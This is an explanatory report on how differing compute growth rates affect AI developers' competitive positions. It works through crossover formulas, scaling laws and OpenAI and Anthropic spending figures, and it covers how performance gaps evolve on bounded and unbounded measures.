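# How steady growth in compute affects an AI developer's competitive position when rivals invest faster

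## Compute, growth rates and what it means to be ahead

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers compete partly through computing power, or *compute*. More compute lets a developer train better models, run more research experiments and serve more users. A developer that adds compute every year can therefore expect to build a better model every year, but its position among its rivals also depends on how fast they add compute.

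Suppose developer A starts with twice the compute of developer B and triples it every year, while B quadruples its own. After four years, A has 81 times the compute it started with, and each of its models has been better than the one before, but it has only 63% as much compute as B. These growth rates are realistic. In *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

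The useful measure of A's position is the compute ratio R, which is A's compute divided by B's at the same moment. R starts at 2 and shrinks by a quarter every year. It takes more work to establish how much a given value of R hurts A through worse products or lost contests.

### Compute and its uses

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the easiest to measure. Analysts count the arithmetic operations in a training run, or the number of chips a developer uses, their electricity use or their cost. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. Developers rarely disclose how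 many chips they use, so many of these estimates start from power or spending and have wide margins of error. The estimates cover the compute a developer uses, including rented compute, which makes up most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use.

A developer uses compute for training, research and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts its data well. Research includes trial runs, the production of artificial training data, and models the developer never releases. Inference means running finished models, mostly for users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs that produced released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax.

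The share of compute that goes to users also varies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion of its $5.8 billion compute bill on inference in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI infers $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference, so inference was about 40% of the total. By November 2026, only about a quarter of Anthropic's capacity served paying customers, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*. Some of that drop may come from comparing dollars with capacity. Still, two developers with equal compute can have quite different amounts left for building the next model. The example assumes that A and B divide their compute in the same proportions, so R is the same for every use.

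### From compute to performance

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by giving a probability to every candidate. Its *loss* is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.3.

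A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates performance, usually loss, to the compute used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 3%. Lowering it by another 3% takes a second doubling, which adds twice as much compute as the first.

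That first law has no floor, though its authors expected the curve to flatten eventually. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models (2022)* added one: a constant for the unpredictability of natural text, which no amount of compute can remove. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of this kind, in which C is the number of operations:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

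The exponent here looks three times as large as the 2020 one, but it applies only to the part of the loss above 1.7. Doubling compute removes about 10% of that part. Tripling it each year, as A does, removes 16%, and quadrupling it, as B does, removes 19%. So in any single year A's improvement looks nearly as good as B's, which is one reason A might not notice that it is falling behind.

Loss does not directly measure how useful a model is, and developers can also turn compute into performance outside training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that improvements increasingly come after the initial training, from refining models and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. Larger training runs still help. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute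 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Their estimate is based on one broad knowledge test and models released up to March 2025, so it provides little information about the methods that have become more important since.

Developers also improve their methods and data, which lets them reach the same performance with fewer operations. This is called *algorithmic progress*. Gundlach and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate that it is equivalent to doubling compute about every eight months, or 2.8x a year. A developer's *effective compute* is its compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

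A *fixed-budget developer*, one whose spending stays constant, still gains effective compute every year. According to the same paper, hardware delivers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year as the year before. Combined with the 2.8x from better algorithms, this means a constant budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute every year. Getting better every year is therefore weak evidence that a developer is keeping up, since it could improve without raising its spending.

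If A and B both get the 2.8x improvement, A's effective compute grows 8.4x a year and B's 11.2x. The ratio between them still shrinks by a quarter a year, because shared progress multiplies both sides and cancels out. Only an improvement that one developer has and the other lacks can change R.

### Two meanings of steady growth

"Steady" growth can mean that a developer adds the same amount of compute every year, such as one more data centre of the same size, or that it multiplies its compute by the same factor every year. The two are indistinguishable over one year, but over four years the difference determines whether the developer can still compete.

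In the table, one unit is the compute B starts with. A starts with two units and gains four in the first year under either plan.

| Year | B, multiplying by 4 | A, multiplying by 3 | R | A, adding 4 units | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 1.13 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 64 | 54 | 0.84 | 14 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 256 | 162 | 0.63 | 18 | 0.07 |

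If A multiplies its compute by a constant factor each year, it stays ahead of B for more than two years and then trails by a gap that still looks recoverable. If A instead adds a fixed amount each year, it falls behind before the end of the second year and has 7% of B's compute by the end of the fourth. In that fourth year, B gains 192 units and A gains four. Adding a fixed amount also slows A's own progress, because its growth factor keeps falling, from 3 in the first year to about 1.3 in the fourth. By the formula above, A then removes 16% of its reducible loss in the first year and only 4% in the fourth, before counting any algorithmic progress.

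In this industry, a rival's compute normally grows by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. Sastry and colleagues show that the training compute of notable models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year, since the deep learning era began around 2010. From here on, steady growth means growth by a constant factor, written *a* for developer A and *b* for developer B, unless the text says that a developer adds a fixed amount.

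The table also shows that the difference in chip counts can mislead. When A multiplies its compute, its lead over B grows from one unit to two in the first year and stays at two in the second. Over the same two years, the ratio of A's compute to B's falls from 2 to 1.13. Scaling laws relate performance to multiples of compute, so the ratio is the better warning that A's advantage is shrinking.

### Three ways of being ahead

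Compute is an input, but customers, governments and rivals care about the output. There are at least three sensible ways to measure how far ahead a developer is, and they can give different results.

The *performance gap* is the difference between two developers' scores on a stated measure. Some measures are bounded, meaning they have a maximum, like a test marked out of 100. The length of task that a model can complete is unbounded, because it could in principle grow forever. Two developers can both score near the maximum on a test while the difference in the length of task their models can complete keeps growing.

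The *time lag* is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A lag is easy to understand, and measuring it requires only a record of when the leader passed each level, not a scale for performance. But how much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. Being six months behind a developer that is improving quickly can be a bigger handicap than being a year behind one that has nearly stalled.

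The *win probability* is the chance that one developer's system beats another's in a direct contest. It matters when the reward goes to whoever does better, however small the margin. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. In algorithmic trading, a marginal advantage in speed lets a trader exploit tiny inefficiencies, and in law, the aim is to defeat the other side's argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) adds a government contract that goes to the best-scoring model. If chance played no part in the scores, the developer with the slightest edge would win such a contract every time, but when luck is involved, the edge only makes winning more likely.

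These three measures can move in opposite directions because they depend on different things. The performance gap depends on how much extra compute still improves performance at the level both developers have reached. Near a ceiling, extra compute adds very little, so the scores converge even as the gap in compute widens. The lag is the time since B passed A's current level, and it keeps growing while B's compute grows faster, however close the scores become. The win probability depends on how the two systems perform against each other, so A's own improvement does not raise it if B has improved by more.

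The running example shows all of this at once. Suppose loss follows the formula above, both developers get the shared 2.8x a year from better algorithms, and the odds of winning equal the compute ratio, which is roughly what Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found for the board game Hex. In year five A is about four months behind B and wins about one contest in three. By year ten the gap in loss has halved. A's lag has meanwhile grown to about 11 months, and it wins one contest in ten. An analyst who tracked only loss would report that A was catching up, and one who tracked only contests would report a rout. Both would be reading the same two compute budgets correctly. (Ten years of quadrupling would multiply B's compute about a million times, so the later figures are arithmetic and not a forecast.)

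In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably as training compute grows. In 2021 Jones found that a player of the board game Hex with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. Pilz and colleagues concluded in 2023 that as a given level of performance gets cheaper, old capabilities spread to smaller developers, while the largest investors tend to reach new ones first. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that diminishing returns would eventually let even developers with fixed budgets draw close to the leaders. In 2026 Fogelson and colleagues, an MIT group that includes all three of the 2025 researchers, showed that this holds on every bounded measure but fails on many unbounded ones.

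## Projecting when a faster-growing rival overtakes

Three numbers are enough for a first estimate of when B will pass A: today's compute ratio and the two growth factors. After t years A has a^t times its starting compute and B has b^t times its own, so the ratio between them is

R(t) = R(0) × (a/b)^t

How fast a developer loses ground depends only on a/b, its annual growth factor divided by its rival's. A developer that grows 3x a year against a rival's 4x loses ground at the same rate as one that grows 1.5x against 2x.

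B draws level when R reaches 1. Setting R(t) to 1 and taking logarithms gives the crossover time:

t = ln R(0) / ln(b/a)

In the running example, this is ln 2 divided by ln(4/3), or 0.693 / 0.288, which is 2.4 years. R keeps halving every 2.4 years, so A has half of B's compute after 4.8 years. After five years, R is about 0.47.

The time until B overtakes A grows only with the logarithm of A's lead, so a larger head start adds little time. A fourfold lead would last 4.8 years, and A would need to start with almost 18 times B's compute to stay ahead for ten years. Faster growth helps A more. If A raised its annual growth factor from 3 to 3.5, its twofold lead would last 5.2 years, slightly longer than the 4.8 years it would get by doubling the lead and still growing 3x a year.

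### Small errors in growth move the date by years

Nobody knows a rival's growth factor exactly, and A may not know its own future growth factor. This table gives the crossover time in years if either factor is off by up to 10%.

| | B grows 3.6x | B grows 4x | B grows 4.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grows 2.7x | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| A grows 3x | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| A grows 3.3x | 8.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

So A's lead might last 17 months or eight years, even with estimates that most analysts would consider good. A 1% error in either growth factor moves the crossover date by about 3.5%, because the formula divides by ln(4/3), which is small. The date is more sensitive when the growth factors are closer together. At 3x against 3.3x, the same 1% error moves it by more than 10%. Errors that inflate both factors by the same proportion don't change the date, as the diagonal of the table shows. An error in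 the starting ratio also has less effect. If the ratio is 2.2 instead of 2, the crossover comes four months later.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described the same problem in planning the company's compute purchases. He said that tiny changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into a very wide range of outcomes one to two years out (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company*, 2026).

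### OpenAI's capacity and Anthropic's spending

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble A and B. OpenAI has more compute, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster.

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo comparing its computing capacity with Anthropic's. OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, and planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. For 2027 it expected a low double-digit number of gigawatts for itself and 7 to 8 for Anthropic, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. Even if Anthropic reached the high end of that range, OpenAI wrote, its own ramp was "materially ahead and widening".

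The memo's figures show OpenAI's lead widening in gigawatts, but they don't settle whether the ratio R will rise or fall. The gap was 0.5 gigawatts in 2025. Even if OpenAI reached only 10 gigawatts in 2027 and Anthropic reached 8, the gap would grow to 2 gigawatts, though R would fall from 1.36 to 1.25. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives 12 gigawatts as a possible reading of "low double-digit", which would raise R to at least 1.5.

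Seven months later, Josh You published estimates for Epoch AI that favour Anthropic, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This is the 4x annual growth mentioned earlier, compared with 3x for OpenAI. For the starting ratio, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion, so R is 2.4. The formula then puts the crossover about three years later, in mid-2028.

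The 2026 figures fit that path so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's spending for the first half at $8.95 billion. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, it will spend about $29 billion over the year, and R will fall from 2.4 to about 1.7.

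### What the two companies have committed to

Both companies have raised their plans since the memo. In February OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports a figure of $856 billion from a presentation that same month, but warns that it covers "computing power and infrastructure" and so may include things the February figure left out. In August OpenAI also leased a single 10-gigawatt campus, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

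Anthropic responded to the memo within about a week by agreeing to spend more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). By November its commitments had reached $895.4 billion, and it cannot back out of most of them, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*, which cites Anthropic's prospectus.

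OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion over five years, an average of $171 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments are larger, at $895 billion, but they run to 2045 and average about $47 billion a year. Only $70 billion of Anthropic's total falls due in the next twelve months, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. That is still 1.75 times its current rate of spending, and it is a minimum, since the company can rent more compute.

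If spending trends continue, Anthropic will overtake OpenAI in 2028, but the companies' announced plans seem to keep OpenAI ahead through 2030. The projections conflict mainly because OpenAI plans to increase its spending more slowly than it has so far. If both trends held until mid-2028, each company would be spending about $460 billion a year, more than half of the $856 billion OpenAI has budgeted for 2026 through 2030. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, OpenAI's annual spending needs to grow only about 1.6x a year to add up to that total. Its power target implies a similar pace, about 1.7x a year from 1.9 gigawatts to 30.

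If OpenAI slows down that much, Anthropic can slow down too and still catch up. Its spending, $29 billion in 2026, would need to grow about 1.9x a year to match what OpenAI plans to spend in 2030. Muppidi and Huang put Anthropic's power capacity at more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, which would need to grow about 1.7x a year to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic aims to double its capacity in 2027.

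The plans also make OpenAI look stronger by comparison because it has announced a target for 2030, 30 gigawatts, and Anthropic has not. The closest figure for Anthropic is its contracted capacity. In *IPO前的军备竞赛*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙 relays an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in the eleven months to September 2026, on top of the 1 to 2 gigawatts it already had. That is roughly half of OpenAI's target, but contracts and targets are not directly comparable. Anthropic's plans have also grown quickly. In December 2025 it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on servers through 2029, and by September its announced deals could cost up to $517 billion over about ten years. OpenAI is probably ahead at the end of 2026, but this evidence is too weak to support a confident forecast for 2030 in either direction.

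### Where such projections go wrong

The ratio between the two companies depends on whether compute is measured in dollars, gigawatts or operations. For each measure, the table applies the growth factors of 3 and 4 to 2025 figures.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | R | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.36 | early 2027 |
| H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.46 | spring 2027 |
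| Spending during 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 2.40 | mid-2028 |

Epoch AI offers several explanations in its documentation for why Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power while spending 42% as much. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have come online late in the year, its custom chips from Amazon and Google may be cheaper, and the two companies may keep their accounts differently. The figure for Anthropic's power is also an estimate by OpenAI, a competitor. Epoch AI allows for bias in that estimate, and its 90% ranges for the two companies' chip counts overlap.

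Strictly, only the last row of the table is valid, because the growth factors of 3 and 4 describe spending. Growth varies by unit as much as the ratio does. During 2025, OpenAI's power grew 3.2x, its chips in H100 equivalents 4.5x and its annual spending 2.4x. Comparing OpenAI's 4.5x growth in chips with Anthropic's 4x growth in spending would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was growing faster, since Anthropic's chips grew 5.7x in H100 equivalents that year.

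A bigger mistake is to count signed capacity as running capacity. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early. Three of those gigawatts came from contracts signed in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. OpenAI had ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts running. Dividing the 10 gigawatts by Anthropic's 1.4 would give an inflated R of about 7.

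Rising prices make Anthropic's spending grow faster than its compute. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis showing that one-year rental contracts for H100 chips cost 60% more than a year ago. Anthropic has had to buy in a hurry, and it agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for the use of Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. From 2025 to 2026 Anthropic's spending looks set to rise about 4.3x and its power only about 2.5x, so it is spending roughly 1.7 times as much per gigawatt. Part of that increase comes from timing, since capacity that arrived late in 2025 added little to that year's spending. Even so, Anthropic has probably closed less of its gap with OpenAI in compute than in dollars, and it is unclear how much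 of the gap in gigawatts it has closed. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May gave each company 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would bring R down to about 1. But if Anthropic ends the year near the 3.5 gigawatts that Muppidi and Huang report and OpenAI still reaches 5, R will be slightly higher than it was a year earlier.

Some data centers also open late or never open. Tangermann cites reporting that developers are delaying or cancelling about half of the data centers due to open in the United States, largely because of a shortage of electrical components. OpenAI paused a project in the United Kingdom over energy costs and dropped one in Norway. Delays hurt whichever company has more of its growth still under construction. Nearly all of OpenAI's 30 gigawatts and Anthropic's 14.8 gigawatts are still being built.

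Contracts can also end early. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total was binding, but that Anthropic could largely cancel its arrangement with xAI, the AI business of SpaceX, with 90 days' notice. According to 龙, either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement this way. SpaceX trains competing models, so a rival could withdraw part of Anthropic's compute within three months.

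The last problem is that early growth from a small base can be a poor guide to later growth. Anthropic's spending rose nearly sixfold from 2023 to 2024, 2.7x in 2025 and about 4.3x in 2026. The average is 4x, but no single year matched it closely. A projection from 2025 alone, when OpenAI's spending grew 2.4x, would have put the crossover in 2032. That date assumes OpenAI spent $6.8 billion in 2024. Epoch AI has also used $5.8 billion, and with that figure OpenAI grew faster than Anthropic in 2025 and the projection never reaches a crossover. The same growth rate also costs more as spending rises. Repeating its 2024 growth would once have cost Anthropic a few billion dollars, whereas quadrupling today's annual rate of about $40 billion takes another $120 billion a year.

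### Longer lead times slow the faster grower more

The formula assumes that both growth factors stay constant, which may not hold because larger compute projects take longer to complete. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the time from planning a project to using the resulting model. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the chip industry has to build new factories, which takes four to five years. Epoch AI estimated at the time that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, someone would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulating delays would push that to around 2035.

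In a simple version of this argument, A's and B's orders keep growing 3x and 4x a year, but each tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the wait for delivery. Without the added wait, A needs 2.1 years to grow tenfold and B needs 1.7. With it, they need 3.1 and 2.7 years, so A's annual growth factor falls from 3 to about 2.1 and B's from 4 to about 2.4. B slows more because it reaches each new scale sooner. A's twofold lead therefore lasts 5.7 years instead of 2.4.

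B can avoid the delay by ordering capacity earlier, but it then takes on more financial risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. With an 18-month wait, a developer whose compute grows 4x a year has to order enough to reach eight times its current compute, while one growing 3x a year has to order enough to reach about five times. If demand is lower than expected, the faster-growing developer still has to pay the larger bill.

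The slowdown that Epoch AI forecast has not appeared so far. OpenAI's compute budget is tripling in 2026, and Anthropic's is growing faster. Five large technology companies spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

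Contrary to the forecast's assumption, investors have not waited for returns from one round of spending before paying for the next. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic building programme, much of which lenders arranged before the company's revenue took off. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack also saved time by having several developers build at five sites at once, for a total of 1.43 gigawatts. However, some of the growth in spending comes from higher rental prices, a sign that supply is not keeping up. OpenAI's target for 2030 also implies slower growth than the 2.2x that Epoch AI started from. The forecast predicted a slowdown too early, but its date for the trillion-dollar cluster may still be right.

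The world's supply of compute also limits growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. From then on, the two can grow little faster than the world's stock of chips, and one can outgrow the other only by taking capacity the other would have had. If neither does, a equals b and R stays constant.

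## Whether the performance gap closes or persists

Once B overtakes A, the compute ratio keeps falling every year. The quality gap between their models eventually shrinks towards zero on bounded measures, such as test scores, but persists on many unbounded ones, such as the length of task a model can complete.

These results come from the two MIT papers introduced earlier. Both study a harsher case than A's, in which the slower developer does not increase its spending at all.

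### A fixed budget against one that grows 3.6x a year

Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers that each start with $1,000 for training, enough for 10^20 operations. The first keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the second multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. That rate is the fivefold annual growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 divided by the 1.4x annual growth in operations per dollar. With the same gains from hardware and algorithms, the first developer's effective compute grows 3.9x a year and the second's grows 14x.

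The paper puts both into the formula given earlier, L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7. The floor of 1.7 is the same for both developers, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other:

gap(t) = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Here both developers start with a reducible loss of 0.85, which is the part of the loss above the floor. The rival reduces it faster, so a gap opens. Later the rival has almost nothing left to reduce while the fixed-budget developer is still improving, so the gap closes.

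| Year | Rival's budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap is widest at the moment when both losses are falling at the same speed. Differentiating the two terms and setting the speeds equal gives

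ln 3.9 × 3.9^(−0.155t) = ln 14 × 14^(−0.155t)

Since 14 divided by 3.9 is 3.6, the growth in the rival's budget, this rearranges to

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6)

which is 0.66 divided by 0.20, or about 3.3 years. The starting budget does not appear in the result, and the rival's growth rate affects it only a little. If the rival merely doubled its budget each year, the gap would peak after 3.8 years instead, at 0.13 rather than 0.20.

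The exponent matters far more. With 0.057, from the 2020 scaling laws, the same formula puts the peak at about nine years, which the paper rounds to ten. Murray's popular article, *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, puts it at roughly five years, which matches the result for neither exponent. In the same article, Jayson Lynch, who co-wrote the paper, draws a business lesson from the curve: "You can think of scale as a short-term strategy".

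The date of the widest gap depends on when the fixed budget could last pay for the best model in the world. For $1,000 that was 2017, so the gap was widest around 2020. For a budget the size of GPT-2's, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, the gap was widest in the early to mid-2020s. If a developer froze its budget at today's frontier, its gap would only now begin to widen.

### What the benchmark and price data showed

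Few customers care about loss directly, so Gundlach and colleagues also converted it into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. The gap in scores follows the same pattern as the gap in loss. If a job takes several correct answers in a row, the developer with the larger budget keeps its advantage for longer. The size of that effect is hard to trust, though, because no model in the data scored above 80% and the fitted curve levels off there. On that curve, even a model with unlimited compute would get five questions in a row right only a third of the time.

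The paper also gives the expected number of tokens a perfect judge would have to read to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts the text better. This number is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. Using the gaps in the table above, it is 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. The models become harder to tell apart, but 220 tokens is only about a paragraph. A human reader would need more text, though any estimate of how much more would be a guess.

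The evidence from real models is mixed. One comparison is between the best available model and the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the gap between them narrowed quickly. But the cheaper model may come from a rich company, which can train a large model, use it to teach a small one, and sell the small one cheaply. The price data are therefore much better evidence of what a customer can buy with a fixed budget than of what a developer can build with one.

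For that question, the authors resorted to parameter counts, which only open models disclose. By that measure the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive. The timing didn't match the theory either. For models with 7 billion parameters, the theory predicts the widest gap around 2027, but the gap in the price data was widest in 2023–2024. The case for convergence rests mostly on the mathematics. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the paper for a general audience, calls the data suggestive but sparse.

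### Why the gap closes on every bounded measure

Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument from loss to any smooth measure that has a ceiling and never falls as compute rises. In a simple version of the proof, the ceiling is 100 points and some amount of effective compute is enough to score 99. The faster-growing developer reaches that amount first, and the slower one reaches it later because its effective compute also grows without limit. From then on, both score between 99 and 100, so the gap is less than a point. The same reasoning works for any smaller margin, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

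If bad questions cap a score at 93, however much compute is used, the argument still holds with 93 as the ceiling. It does not depend on the loss formula or on any limit to how fast the rival grows, but it also does not establish when the gap would close.

Even as the gap in percentage points closes, the remaining difference can matter. A model that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time are less than a point apart, but over a million transactions the first makes 10,000 mistakes and the second 1,000. In the paper's model, an answer of T tokens with reducible loss L per token is entirely correct with probability e^(−LT). For small losses the error rate is roughly L × T, so halving the errors requires halving the loss, which takes about 90 times as much compute.

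The ratio between the error rates keeps growing even as the gap in scores closes. With the exponent of 0.155, A makes about 12% more errors than B in year five of the running example and 40% more in year ten. Whether that counts as falling behind depends on how much harm an error does. A bank might notice the difference even if a student using a chatbot for revision hardly would.

### When the gap persists on unbounded measures

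Removing the ceiling is not quite enough to keep a gap open. A measure can grow forever but so slowly that even exponential differences in compute stop mattering. Fogelson and colleagues locate the boundary at the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. For a measure P(C) with no ceiling, the gap closes if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C grows

The theorem has one technical condition, that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap closes on it and "mighty" otherwise.

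The double logarithm follows from exponential growth in compute. If two developers start with the same compute and multiply it each year by a and b respectively, the logarithms of their compute after t years are about t × ln a and t × ln b. The difference between these logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio approaches ln b / ln a. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so if a measure follows log log C, where C is compute, the gap between the developers approaches a fixed size. The gap shrinks to zero if the measure grows more slowly than log log C.

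Very little grows as slowly as log log C. A millionfold increase in C, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations, raises log log C by 7%. Doubling log log C from its value at 10^20 operations would take 10^921 operations. Any unbounded measure on which people have seen steady progress has been growing much faster than log log C, and if it continues to do so, the gap on that measure will persist.

Suppose a score is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, rising ten points with each tenfold increase. Two developers are then ten points apart for every factor of ten between their effective compute. Shared progress raises both scores equally, so it doesn't change the gap. In the running example, A is 3.2 points behind B in year five and 9.5 points behind in year ten, and the gap grows by another 1.25 points every year after that. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the ability that underlies many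 benchmarks seems to behave this way, even though each benchmark has a maximum score.

Task length seems to grow faster still. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tested whether it follows a power law in compute, meaning that each doubling of compute multiplies the length of task a model can complete by the same factor. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but are trained with the same methods. Compute varied by a factor of about 10,000. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after a correction for how far each model's balance of size and training data was from the most efficient one. They do not consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line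 flattened somewhat at the top.

### One trend in task length, two different gaps

The clearest example in the 2026 paper uses data from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and rates a model by the length of task it completes 50% of the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that this length doubles every seven months at the frontier and passes one hour in early 2025. Their fixed-budget developer matches the frontier's effective compute in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and then stops raising its spending.

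From then on its effective compute grows 3.8x a year, while the frontier's grows 11.4x. The ratio that matters is

ln 3.8 / ln 11.4 ≈ 0.55

Each year, the fixed-budget developer makes 0.55 years' worth of the frontier's progress. After four years it is where the frontier was after 2.2 years, so it is 1.8 years behind. The following table shows the effect of this lag on two measures. The success rates use METR's finding that the tasks a model completes half the time are about five times as long as those it completes 80% of the time.

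| Years since GPT-4 | Task length, frontier | Task length, fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task, frontier | Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 30% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 5 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |

The same trend and the same lag widen the performance gap on one measure and narrow it on another. Between year four and year eight, the gap in task length grows from ten hours to about 1,300, while the gap in success on one-hour tasks shrinks from 33 percentage points to 7.

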